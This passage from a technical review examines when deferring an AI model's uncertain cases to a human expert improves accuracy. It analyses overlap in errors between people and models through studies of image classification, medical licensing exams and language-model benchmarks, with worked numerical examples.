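Deferral breaks even when the expert is exactly as accurate as the model on the deferred cases. Zellinger and Thomson assumed a perfect expert, but the break-even accuracy can be estimated from their figures. Qwen3 was right on at most 74% of the roughly 38 questions it deferred, so an expert needs at most 74% accuracy to break even. That figure is based on an error rate of just under 1% on the other questions, but the paper's conclusion gives 0.5%. If 0.5% applies at the same deferral rate, about 12 of the model's 14 errors were among the deferred questions, and the break-even accuracy is 68%. The break-even accuracy is therefore roughly 72%.

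Deferring to a mathematician who is right on 85% of all the questions would do slightly more harm than good if kappa were 0.2. The model is right on 97.2% of the questions, and at that kappa the mathematician would be right on only about 69% of the deferred ones. A mathematician as accurate as the model would be right on about 90% of the deferred questions, even at a kappa of 0.3. For a very accurate model, the expert's overall accuracy can therefore matter as much as the overlap in errors.

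The break-even point also rises as the model defers more. DeepSeek R1 made 29 errors on the same 500 questions. Deferring the riskiest 38 raised its accuracy on the remaining questions by about two percentage points, so about 11 of those 38 answers were wrong. Deferring 100 left about 12 errors among the other 400, so the next 62 questions contained only about six. The model was right on about 71% of the first batch and 90% of the second. An expert who was right on 85% of both would add a net of about five correct answers in the first batch and lose about three in the second. Deferring all 100 would therefore produce a small average gain, even though the model should have kept the last 62.

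### Combining two answers instead of choosing one

Deferral uses either the model's or the expert's answer on each case. A system could instead collect both answers on every case and combine them, which takes more of the expert's time. The best possible combination is at least as accurate as the best deferral rule, because it could always use the answer that deferral would have chosen. Research on combining answers shows how shared difficulty limits even this more powerful method.

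Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, distorted 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. They asked 145 people to sort the images into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and boat. Each person classified 200 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image networks, each in four versions with different amounts of training on noisy images, classified the same images. On some images, at least four of the five networks were right and at most one of six people was. On others, all six people were right and confident, and at most one network was right.

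The researchers fitted a statistical model in which each judge has a hidden score for every category on every image. Two judges' scores are correlated if both tend to favour the same category on an image for reasons other than its being correct. This correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A network therefore gave a person a more independent second opinion than another person would.

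They call a person and a network complementary if the pair is more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This is stricter than the usual definition, which only requires the pair to do better than either judge alone. Their main result is a proof that a pair can be complementary only if the two judges' accuracies are close enough, and that the permitted gap depends on the correlations. In 320 comparisons across noise levels and networks, the person and network in complementary pairs had fairly similar accuracies. Adding AlexNet, the weakest network, to one person sometimes helped less than adding a second person.

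The proof shows how close in strength a person and a network must be for the pair to beat two people or two networks. A judge's strength is the average lead of the correct category in its hidden scores, relative to the noise. With the correlations that the researchers used for their prediction (0.33 between person and network, 0.62 between people and 0.71 between networks), a weaker network has to be at least 79% as strong as the person to be a better partner than a second person. A weaker person has to be at least 72% as strong as the network to be a better partner than a second network. If the person's and network's scores were uncorrelated, these thresholds would fall to 48% and 41%, so a very weak partner would still help less than a second judge of the same kind.

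This resembles the condition for deferral, where the gain also disappears at a lower kappa when the expert is less accurate. But a combination can use how sure each judge is. At the highest noise level, the pairs were right on 74.8% of images when the method used both judges' confidence and their typical confusions between categories, and on 63.6% when it used only their labels. More correlation can also help a combination when one judge is much weaker than the other, because the weaker judge's score reveals some of the noise in the stronger one's, and deferral can't use the second judge's score in this way.

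Other methods assume there is no such correlation. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, treat the person's label and the model's probabilities as conditionally independent given the true category. Among photographs of cats, for example, whether the person says "cat" is assumed to be unrelated to how sure the model is. This is the assumption of constant accuracy, applied separately to each category, and it makes the combination easy to calculate. The method multiplies the model's probability for each category by how often people give the person's label to items in that category, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For one noisy photograph of a bear, the person said "dog" and the model gave "bear" a probability of 0.78. The combined answer was "bear", with a probability of 0.74.

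Combining people's answers with a network's reduced errors. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs labelled by online annotators, people were wrong on 4.62% of images and one network on 6.10%, but the combination was wrong on 2.85%. On noisy photographs, people were wrong on 9.99%, a network on 11.1%, and the combination on 6.62%.

Kerrigan and colleagues also tested the assumption using conditional mutual information, which measures how much the model's label reveals about the person's label once the true category is known. It is 0 if the two are independent. On CIFAR-10H it was between 0.030 and 0.043 for four networks, which they read as little or no dependence. On the noisy photographs it was about 0.12 at the lowest noise level and 0.31 to 0.36 at the highest, which they read as weak dependence. Part of that rise is automatic, because judges who make more errors have more errors in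 common. As a second check, they found that the model gave the correct category a slightly higher average probability on images the person got right than on all images, mainly for the noisier photographs.

The CIFAR-10H result is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because two accurate judges make too few errors for the mutual information between their records of right and wrong answers to be large. If two judges are each right on 95% of images and have a kappa of 0.33, the mutual information is only 0.03 nats (0.04 bits). A value near zero is therefore compatible with an overlap in errors that would remove a third of the gain from deferral. Assuming independence was good enough to improve the combined answers, but it doesn't follow that a person would be as accurate as usual on the images that are hard for a model.

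### What a learned deferral rule can recover

A rule based only on the model's confidence defers every doubtful case, including those the expert is also likely to get wrong. A learned rule uses records of the expert's past answers to estimate which cases the expert is more likely than the model to get right, and defers only those.

Suppose that in the worked example the expert is right on 60% of the 200 deferred cases overall, but on 80% of one half and 40% of the other. The model is right on 65% of each half. Deferring all 200 gives the system an accuracy of 89%, which is worse than the model alone. A learned rule that can tell the two halves apart defers only the first 100 cases and gets 80 + 65 = 145 of the 200 right. This raises the system's accuracy to 91.5% and halves the number of cases the expert has to look at, but it is still well short of the 94% expected from an expert with constant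 accuracy. If the expert were right on 60% of each half, the best rule would defer none of the 200 cases and the gain would be zero, because learning when to defer can't make the expert more accurate on cases that are hard for both.

A deferral rule can be right on no more than the share of cases where the model, the person or both are right. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule could have raised the model's accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points. Their confidence-based rule raised it by 0.4 points. Real rules normally fall well below the limit because they have to choose before anyone knows who is right.

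Mozannar and Sontag tested learned deferral on CIFAR-10H with a simulated annotator, drawing its answer for each image at random from the real annotators' labels. The annotator alone was right on 95.22% of all images. The learned rule deferred 48% of images to the annotator, and the combined system was right on 96.29% of all images. Since the model was right on 99.2% of the images it kept, the annotator was right on about 93% of the deferred ones. A simpler method trained the model separately, then compared its confidence with an estimate of the annotator's. It deferred 21% of images, and the annotator was right on about 91% of those. The system was right on 95.09% of all images, slightly less than the annotator alone.

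With the learned rule, the annotator would have been right on about 97% of the retained images and the model was right on 99.2%, so the gain over the annotator was about one percentage point. If the annotator had been equally accurate on every kind of image, at 95.22%, the gain would have been about two points. With the simpler method, the annotator and the model were about equally accurate on the retained images, so the system saved four fifths of the annotator's work but did not improve accuracy. These estimates are approximate because they come from averages over ten trials, but they show a moderate fall in accuracy even with everyday photographs and labels from ordinary people.

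Training can also make the model better where the expert is weak. In a simulation by Mozannar and Sontag, the data came from two groups, and the expert was very accurate on one of them. The model could draw only a straight boundary between categories, so it couldn't fit both groups well. When it was trained separately from the deferral rule, it compromised between the groups. Training the two together let the model concentrate on the group that the expert found hard, which raised the system's accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on average over 200 simulated datasets. This works only if the model can learn to do well on the cases that the expert finds hard. If the photographs don't contain enough information to tell two diseases apart, concentrating on those cases won't help.

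Learned deferral rules also depend on good estimates of the expert's accuracy on each case. Verma and Nalisnick compared two training methods. With the first, the estimated chance that a simulated expert was right differed from the actual rate by an average of 7.6 percentage points, even after they cut off values above 100%. With their own method, the difference was 3.0 points. These errors matter little in the worked example, where the expert is expected to be 20 points more accurate than the model on the deferred cases. They matter more when a real expert and a model are within a few points of each other, which is also when shared difficulty is most likely to have removed the gain from deferral.

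### Information that the model does not have

Experts can avoid sharing a model's difficulties mainly by knowing something the model doesn't, such as what an examination of the patient shows. Verma and Nalisnick point out that this extra knowledge allows an expert to outperform the best possible classifier. Without it, an ideal model trained on unlimited data would be at least as accurate as the person on every case, so deferral could not improve accuracy. Real models are not ideal, so people can also help where the model had too little data or was too simple.

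Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two clusters of cases, each hard for a model for a different reason. In the first, the boundary between the two categories is complicated, and a model could learn it only from a large amount of data. In the second, the categories overlap completely in the model's data, and only the expert's extra information separates them. The system does not have that information, but it can still identify the second cluster from the expert's record if the expert has been right on similar cases before.

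Deferral can fail to improve accuracy even when the expert has information the model lacks, because it uses only the expert's final decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni et al., 2025) gives an example with four possible diagnoses, where two yes-or-no facts determine which one is correct. The model knows the first fact, for instance from the patient's vital signs, and the expert knows the second from talking to the patient. Each can rule out two diagnoses and has to guess between the other two. If both guess at random, each is right half the time, and no deferral rule can do better than 50%. Kappa is 0 in this case, so shared difficulty doesn't explain the lack of gain. If the expert instead reports the second fact to a model that uses both, the system is right every time.

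Pugnana and colleagues call this approach learning to ask. A standard model handles most cases, and a second model, trained on the same data plus the expert's input, handles the rest. That input could be a diagnosis, a level of confidence, an extra test result or a written report. When the expert can contribute to only a limited share of cases, the best policy is to ask about those where the second model is expected to reduce the error most, which may not be the cases where the standard model is least sure. The drawback is that the training data must include the expert's input in a form a model can use, and an emergency doctor may not have time to provide it.

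Hospitals can test whether their experts have such information before changing how they work. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) argues that if two patients have identical X-rays and a doctor can still tell which one has a collapsed lung, the doctor must know something that the X-ray does not contain. Identical X-rays are rare, so the method sorts patients into groups within which no model of a chosen type can do much better than making the same prediction for every patient. It then checks whether the doctor's predictions are related to the outcome within each group. If they are, a simple formula that uses the doctor's predictions will predict better than any model of that type.

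For example, suppose half the patients in such a group have the disease. A model can do little better than give everyone a 50% chance, which has an average squared error of 0.25. If the doctor is right about 70% of the ill patients and 70% of the healthy ones, a formula that gives a 70% chance to those the doctor calls ill and 30% to the others has an error of 0.21. If the doctor's answers are unrelated to the disease, the formula doesn't use them, so consulting the doctor doesn't make the predictions worse.

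Alur and colleagues found that models diagnosed disease from chest X-rays more accurately than doctors on average, but that the doctors' judgment could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. The doctors' judgment also added information on patients for whom several models agreed. Deferral based on confidence could miss some of these patients, because models that agree may also be confident. A positive result does not prove that the doctors had information from outside the X-ray, because the test only rules out models of the type the researchers chose. A doctor may have noticed something in the image that a better model could learn to use.

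## Image recognition experiments with people and neural networks

Vision research has the most detailed records of which inputs people and AI models get wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists have shown the same images to people and neural networks, mostly to find out whether networks recognise objects the way people do. Their data are also useful for studying deferral, because they record which images people and networks each got right or wrong.

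### Glimpses of altered photographs

When Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in 2020, they analysed experiments in which people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Sixteen convolutional networks, the standard kind of image classifier at the time, classified the same images. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. To get a score for "dog", the researchers averaged a network's probabilities for all the dog breeds.

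People and networks were both right on about 96% of ordinary photographs, which left few errors to compare. Most of the experiments therefore used altered images. Some were line drawings or black silhouettes. Others combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, for instance a cat with the skin of an elephant. On 1,280 of these texture-shape conflict images, the researchers found the following values of kappa:

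| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a widely used network | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S, a network built to resemble the primate visual system | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

At face value, these figures support deferral. If a person and a network were equally accurate and had a kappa of 0.068, about 93% of the expected gain would remain. For two equally accurate networks with a kappa of 0.711, only 29% would remain, so a second network would be a poor replacement for the person.

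But the people were more accurate than the networks. People tend to name the shape in a conflict image, while these networks relied heavily on texture. If shape counts as the right answer, the networks get many images wrong that people find easy, and that gap in accuracy is enough to keep kappa low.

Networks that did better on ImageNet did not generally make more human-like errors. Among the sixteen networks, ImageNet accuracy had no relation to kappa with people on the conflict images or the line drawings. On silhouettes, where people were right 75% of the time and networks 54%, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had a higher kappa with people. On ordinary photographs they had a lower kappa, although only two people took part in that experiment.

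### Seventeen sets of images and 52 networks

A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported a much larger comparison, with 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. In some sets, every photograph was changed in one way, for example into a sketch. Others had noise, blur or another distortion added at several strengths. Each image again appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain, because most of the networks process an image in a single pass.

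The 52 networks included convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design. Some had learned from as many as 940 million images. OpenAI's CLIP had learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web.

The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 sets. The sets fell into two groups by kappa. In one group of 12, which included noisy, low-contrast and rotated images, the networks were more accurate than people. Kappa between networks and people was far lower there than kappa between people, and it was no higher for the more accurate networks.

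On the other five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, texture-shape conflicts and blurred images), people were more accurate than the networks. On these sets, a network's accuracy predicted its kappa with people almost perfectly, and networks trained on very large collections came closest to people. On the sketches, a few of these networks, including CLIP, shared more errors with people than with standard networks.

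The limits on kappa could produce part of this pattern. Suppose a person is right on 80% of the images in a set. The highest kappa a network can reach with that person depends on the network's own accuracy:

| Network accuracy | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible kappa | 0.29 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

The limit on kappa rises as a network's accuracy approaches the person's and falls as the network becomes more accurate than the person. Kappa could therefore rise on sets where networks are less accurate than people, and stay flat or fall on sets where they are more accurate, without any change in how the networks recognise objects. The networks may still have become more like people on the five sets, but the rise in kappa is weaker evidence of this than it appears.

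Differences in accuracy probably do not fully explain the gap between people and networks. Qian and colleagues used a measure that removes the effect of accuracy to compare brain recordings from two macaques with 43 networks trained on ImageNet. The correlation was 0.57 between the two animals and averaged 0.29 between an animal and a network, with lower values for networks that did better on ImageNet. These results come from monkeys, but they are consistent with the kappa values.

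Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to the ranking of 52 networks from this comparison. They found that the gap between people and networks remained, but they note that two people usually have similar accuracies, so a higher kappa between people was likely from the start.

CLIP was the closest to people, but the order of the networks was less certain. Klein and colleagues resampled the images 10,000 times and ranked the networks again each time. Kendall's τ between these rankings and the original was 0.88 on average, which means that about 94% of pairs of networks kept their order and 6% swapped.

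Klein and colleagues did a similar analysis for Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour. Another version of CLIP ranked first, but any other network in the top ten could have been second. These data are therefore too noisy to show which of two similar networks makes errors that overlap less with people's.

### Newer networks and vision-language models

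The networks in the 2021 comparison are now more than five years old. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models on 14 of that comparison's 17 image sets. The models included BLIP and several versions of CLIP. These are vision-language models, which learn from images together with text.

The strengths of different distortions, such as blur and noise, are hard to compare, so the researchers ranked 65 combinations of distortion type and strength by how much each lowered people's accuracy. They then grouped the combinations, from nearly undistorted to unrecognisable. They left out the unrecognisable group, in which people did no better than guessing, because random errors can't reveal shared difficulty.

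Kappa was almost always higher between two people than between a person and a model. One person's mistake on a distorted image predicted another person's answer better than it predicted any model's. The vision-language models made the most human-like errors overall.

Under mild distortions, vision transformers resembled people least, although they were often more accurate than convolutional networks on clear images. Under strong blur or noise, the kappa between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero, while vision transformers scored about as high as the vision-language models. To compare models, the researchers divided each model's score by the score between people. This adjusts for how much people disagree about an image but does not remove the effect of unequal accuracy.

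Xu, Dickens and colleagues also compared the wrong answers that people and models gave. Under mild distortions, when a person and a model both misidentified an image, they often chose the same wrong category. For several models, this happened nearly as often as it did between two people. The researchers suggest that some distorted images contain a "false lead" that causes people and models to make the same mistake. A person checking a model's answer on such an image may be likely to approve it.

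In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that blur and noise no longer test newer models properly, because the web images these models learn from already contain both. The researchers designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. In one, small tiles cut from other pictures replace the photograph. In another, square patches of other images cover most of the object.

Nineteen students each classified 600 images into 16 categories. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and 2 seconds to answer, and they earned a bonus for good results. The table compares their average accuracy with that of the best of 18 models on each distortion.

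| Distortion | Average person | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph rebuilt from tiles of other images | 50.8% | 53.6% |
| Shifted strips and colours | 71.0% | 78.2% |
| Photograph redrawn as short vertical lines | 43.6% | 58.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 53.1% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes over the object | 34.3% | 81.0% |
| Patches of other images over the object | 29.1% | 53.4% |

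The most accurate network overall was right on 67.5% of images, and the average person was right on 47.0%. Two general-purpose vision-language models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of the images.

Kappa between networks and people ranged from about 0 to 0.4, as it had for older networks. Only one person saw each image, so there is no kappa between people for comparison. Li and colleagues conclude that networks have overtaken people by using different cues, such as the strips of background that remain visible between the patches.

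The average person could help the network much less here than in the 2021 experiments, where a low kappa suggested a large gain from deferral. The best network's accuracy is 67.5% and the average person's is 47.0%. With a kappa of 0.2, the person would be right on about 31% of the images that the network gets wrong. A kappa of 0 would raise this only to 47%. Deferral would help only if the network's confidence were a very good predictor of its errors.

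### Easy and impossible photographs

Experiments with unaltered photographs give a different impression. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) examined how 11 very different models, including a vision transformer, a heavily compressed network and CLIP, classified the 50,000 ImageNet photographs set aside for testing.

All the models, or all but one, were right on 46.0% of the photographs, which the researchers call trivial. All, or all but one, were wrong on 11.5%, which they call impossible. On the remaining 42.5%, at least two models were right and at least two were wrong. If the photographs had been equally difficult and the models' errors independent, almost none would have been trivial or impossible. Wrong reference labels, which affect roughly 6% of these photographs, explain only a small part of the impossible group.

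The trivial and impossible photographs also help explain why networks have so many errors in common. In a separate test, kappa between variants of one network was around 0.7, but it dropped close to 0 for many pairs when the researchers removed these photographs. Some of that fall is automatic, because removing the photographs on which every network agrees also removes agreement. Still, kappa clearly depends on the mix of images as well as on which networks or people are being compared.

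The researchers then tested whether people could tell the two extremes apart. Nine participants saw 149 pairs of photographs. In each pair, every network had classified one photograph correctly and misclassified the other. The participants chose the photograph they thought would be easier for a network. They had unlimited time, and two of them knew nothing about image networks.

The nine participants picked the photograph that was easier for a neural network 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and the lowest individual score was 72%. They also tended to get the same pairs wrong, with an average kappa of 0.59 between participants. People evidently have a fairly good idea of what makes a photograph difficult for a network.

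### Why kappa can be low when difficulty is shared

Participants in the pair test predicted a network's errors rather than classifying the photographs themselves. A person can see that a cluttered desk will confuse a network and still name every object on it, so good predictions don't imply that the person would fail on the same photographs. The pairs also came from the two extremes of difficulty, so participants didn't have to order the 42.5% of photographs in between, which would probably have been much harder.

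Kappa can be low even when people fail more often on the images that are hard for a network. Suppose a network is wrong on 200 of 1,000 photographs, and a person is wrong on 24 of those 200 (12%) and 24 of the other 800 (3%). The person is four times as likely to fail where the network fails, but kappa is only 0.13 because the person makes too few errors to overlap much with the network's.

The effect on deferral is also small in this example. The person is right on 88% of the photographs the network gets wrong, compared with 95% of all photographs. If the network deferred exactly its errors to the person, the gain would be 92% of the expected gain. The loss would be much larger if the network were more accurate than the person, as it was on most of the distortions in *LAION-C*.

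The way researchers calculate kappa can also hide shared difficulty. In the 2021 comparison, they calculated it separately for each strength of each distortion and then averaged the results. This suits a study of whether people and networks process images alike, but it doesn't capture that heavy noise makes images harder for both.

For example, suppose half the images in a set are clear and half are noisy. A person and a network are each right on 90% of the clear images and 40% of the noisy ones, and their errors are independent within each half. Kappa is then 0 within each half but 0.27 for the whole set. If the network deferred the noisy images to the person, the person would be right on 40% of them, compared with 65% of all images. For a hospital that receives both sharp and blurred photographs, the kappa for the whole set is the relevant one.

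How much the hard cases for people and networks overlap also depends on the images used. Ordinary photographs vary in clutter, viewpoint and how much of the object is visible, which can make an image harder for both. Laboratory distortions often affect one much more than the other. A checkerboard of light and dark squares barely reduces the best networks' accuracy but halves people's, compared with a clear photograph. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a particular network would do no better than guessing. Experiments designed to separate people from networks will tend to find less overlap than experiments with ordinary photographs.

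### What makes an image hard

In a second experiment, Meding and colleagues asked eight people to describe 300 photographs, 100 each from the trivial, impossible and in-between groups. For each photograph, participants counted the object categories, judged whether there was a main one, and said whether the presentation was unusual, for example in viewpoint, size or position. The researchers compared these answers with how often the networks were right.

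| Participants' judgement | Average network accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clear main category | 64% |
| Possibly a main category | 44% |
| No main category | 37% |
| Normal presentation | 61% |
| Slightly odd presentation | 55% |
| Very odd presentation | 34% |

Networks also did worse as the number of categories in the photograph rose (a correlation of −0.37). No single feature explained the difficulty, and the participants agreed only moderately on what counted as odd.

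A photograph with several objects is hard for a network partly because ImageNet accepts only one answer. The network may name an object that is in the picture but is not the labeled one, and a person giving a single answer could easily do the same. In that case, the shared error comes from the label, and a hospital or company that needed to know about every object would not consider it a difficulty.

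Unusual views seem to be harder for networks than for people. Ollikka and colleagues found in 2024 that people, given enough time, beat deep networks at recognising objects in unusual poses. According to Klein and colleagues, that work reported kappa, a measure of overlap in errors, without confidence intervals, so it is better evidence about accuracy than about the exact overlap. In the 2021 comparison, turning a photograph by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50% for one group of networks, which had been trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image.

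Some categories are harder for people than for networks, or the reverse, because the two have learned different things. One standard network's ten best ImageNet categories included the earthstar (a fungus), the proboscis monkey and the limpkin (a wading bird). Its ten worst included the ladle, the spatula and the computer screen. Most people would recognise a ladle at once but could not name a limpkin, though a birdwatcher could name both. Even with clear photographs, the overlap between a network's errors and a person's therefore depends on which person is tested.

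People also disagree about what a picture shows, and the CIFAR-10H dataset records this disagreement for each image. Peterson and colleagues, who published the dataset in 2019, showed that training networks on people's uncertainty makes the networks' classifications more robust. This uncertainty also limits how accurate a system can be when it defers to a person. If 60% of annotators call a blurry animal a cat and 40% call it a dog, a system that passes the image to one annotator gets the right answer at most 60% of the time.

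Meding and colleagues found that such ambiguity explains little of the disagreement between networks on the in-between photographs. In an earlier study of label errors, at least one of five raters disagreed with the others on about 9% of the in-between photographs, almost the same rate as for all the photographs. In the 2021 comparison, four people classified 607 undistorted in-between photographs into the 16 broad categories, and all four agreed on 85% of them.

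Most photographs that the networks disagree on are fairly clear to people. However, the comparison favors people, because they chose among 16 categories and the networks chose among 1,000. Telling a dog from a cat, for example, is much easier than telling two breeds of terrier apart.

### Viewing time

People in the 2020 and 2021 experiments saw each image for a fifth of a second. This made the comparison with single-pass networks fairer, but Geirhos and colleagues note that people might do better with more time. A dermatologist can study a photograph for as long as necessary, so the laboratory figures probably understate people's accuracy on deferred images. Ollikka and colleagues' result suggests that extra time helps especially with odd views, which are also hard for networks.

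More time helps people correct mistakes they made because they were rushed, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap between their errors and a network's. A larger share of the remaining mistakes will involve images that lack the information needed for a right answer, and a network is likely to fail on many of those too. A person with unlimited time could therefore be more accurate than one who gets only a glimpse and also have a higher kappa with the network.

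Li and colleagues gave people more than ten times as long to look as in the earlier experiments, and the best networks still beat the average person on every distortion. The distortions and networks were also different, so this doesn't isolate the effect of time, but it suggests that more time can't make up for information the distortions removed. Extra time probably helps more when the object is visible but unusual.

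### Lay participants and missing confidence scores

None of these experiments tested specialists at their own work. They used everyday categories that adults already know, such as bears, boats and bottles, so most errors came from difficulty seeing the objects rather than from lack of knowledge. This makes the experiments more relevant to specialists than a science quiz for the public would be, but kappa for everyday objects is still a poor estimate of kappa for skin lesions.

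The experiments also measured mainly errors, not the networks' confidence, so they can't show, for example, how many of the impossible photographs a deferral system would pass to a person and how many the network would get confidently wrong.

To measure people's accuracy on deferred images, researchers would need to rank the images by a network's confidence and score people's answers on the ones with the lowest confidence. For everyday objects, they could do this without new participants, because the 2021 team published its images, the code to run new networks on them, and its participants' answers.

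## Test questions and puzzles answered by people and language models

Exam boards and quiz services record how often people get each question right, and public leaderboards do the same for thousands of language models, so researchers can compare people and models question by question, often without recruiting participants. Like the image experiments, most of these comparisons measure errors rather than confidence.

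### How researchers estimate a question's difficulty

The most direct measure of difficulty for people is the share who answer correctly. Where nobody has recorded people's answers, researchers use the school grade a question was written for, an expert's rating of easy, medium or hard, or a feature of the question such as the number of steps in its solution. Expert ratings can be reasonable substitutes. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) compares such ratings with American pupils' results on mathematics word problems from NAEP, a national school assessment. Pupils in different grades did better on the questions rated easy than on those rated hard.

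For models, the share that answer correctly is misleading if different models tried different questions. Item response theory, which testing organisations developed for exams, corrects for this by estimating each model's ability (θ) and each question's difficulty (β) together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model,

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

| | Question with difficulty 0 | Question with difficulty 2 |
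|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 0 | 50% | 12% |
| Model with ability 2 | 88% | 50% |

Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded answers most likely. Suppose half the models that tried question A got it right, as did half of those that tried question B, but only strong models tried B. The formula then rates B as harder. If every model has answered every question, the formula ranks the questions in the same order as the share of models that got each one right.

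### Weak agreement on benchmark and exam questions

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of questions from the answers of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard. They then calculated the rank correlation between these difficulties and several human-based measures. The table gives the number of questions used to calculate the correlations for each dataset.

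| Dataset | Questions | Models | Correlation with human-based measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 1,170 | 5,611 | Weakly positive for all measures, including grade level and expert rating |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 5,870 | 0.49 with number of solution steps |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 1,324 | 4,437 | 0.56 with answer length, −0.08 with number of solution steps |
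| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 12,032 | 4,359 | Mostly zero or negative, −0.28 with answer length |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 756 | 4,433 | −0.13 with answer length |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 5,250 | 4,354 | Below 0.49 for all measures |

Kordi and colleagues conclude that different things make a question hard for people and for models. But none of their measures of human difficulty is the share of people who got the question right. A long answer can be easy to work out, and the measures don't consistently agree with one another. Weak correlations between these measures and model difficulty could therefore mean that the measures are poor guides to what people find hard.

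*Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compares how difficult exam questions were for students and for 13 models. The study was done with the institute that sets the exams, which students take after their second and fifth years, and uses student results from 119,878 sittings between 2019 and 2024. On questions without images, the rank correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.32 for the second-year exam (3,227 questions) and 0.33 for the fifth-year exam (3,244 questions). The largest models got nearly everything right, so many questions were probably about equally easy for the models, which would lower the correlation.

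Other comparisons with people's actual results find a similar overlap. In 2024, Park and colleagues used the Rasch model to estimate question difficulty from the answers of 65 language models. These estimates had a correlation of 0.35 with difficulty for people, according to *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compares people with AI agents that search 800 PDF documents for answers to 500 questions. People and the agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro were each right about 82% of the time, but their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24. Kappa between people and the other agents was as low as 0.06.

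The people and the Gemini agent were equally accurate, so a kappa of 0.24 implies that people would be right on about 62% of the questions the agent gets wrong, and that deferring to people would still give 76% of the expected gain.

### Sentences that mislead people and models

The highest correlations come from sentences that linguists chose because people misread them. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested seven types of these sentences. Four types were garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest the wrong reading. For example, "The chef hired last month worked overtime" seems at first to describe a chef who hired someone. The other three types had clauses nested inside one another, several negations, or two similar nouns that are easy to confuse.

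Participants saw each sentence one word at a time, at two words a second, and then had five seconds to answer a question about it. Ten people answered each question, and 31 language models answered the same ones. People were right on 28.3% of the difficult sentences on average, ranging from 13.3% to 41.7% across the seven sentence structures. The researchers ranked the structures by average accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini matched the human ranking best, with a rank correlation of 0.929, and among models with published sizes, larger ones generally matched it better.

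The seven averages come from 269 sentences, with 45 for one structure, 24 for another and 40 for each of the rest. But the correlation has only seven data points. A value of 0.929 means that o4-mini's order differed from people's by two swaps of neighbouring structures, and one more swap could have lowered it to 0.89. People's averages for two of the structures were 28.0% and 29.7%, so sampling error could easily have reversed their order. The correlation is also the highest of 31, and picking the highest of many tends to overstate the true value.

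The high correlation doesn't mean people are good at correcting these mistakes. With little or no extra reasoning, GPT-5 was right on 46.8% of the garden-path sentences and 93.7% of the others, compared with 25.8% and 32.4% for people. People would do better with more time to read, but reasoning for longer also raised GPT-5's average by 23.6 points.

The researchers also reworded each sentence to remove the difficulty. People and mid-strength models did worse on the original sentences than on the reworded ones. The weakest models failed both versions and the strongest got both right, so neither group showed this gap. A model's difficulties can therefore resemble people's at one stage of development but not after it improves.

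### Difficulty across kinds of question and within one kind

A correlation over seven structures shows whether people and models find the same structures hard, but not whether they find the same sentences within a structure hard. The answers to these two questions can differ.

| Question | People right | Models right |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling 1 | 80% | 94% |
| Spelling 2 | 84% | 98% |
| Spelling 3 | 88% | 92% |
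| Spelling 4 | 92% | 96% |
| Logic 1 | 40% | 64% |
| Logic 2 | 44% | 68% |
| Logic 3 | 48% | 62% |
| Logic 4 | 52% | 66% |

The rank correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for language models is exactly 0 within both the spelling questions and the logic questions. Over all eight questions it is 0.76, only because logic is harder than spelling for both people and models. Pooling different kinds of questions inflates the correlation, just as mixing clear and noisy photographs inflates kappa.

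The relevant figure depends on which questions the deferral system receives. A system that receives all eight questions would mostly pass the logic ones to people, who answer them correctly 46% of the time instead of their usual 66%. A system that receives only logic questions would pass along those that are hardest for the model, which are no harder than average for people. A skin clinic is closer to the second situation, so a high correlation across a broad mix of tasks would overstate the drop in human accuracy it should expect on deferred cases.

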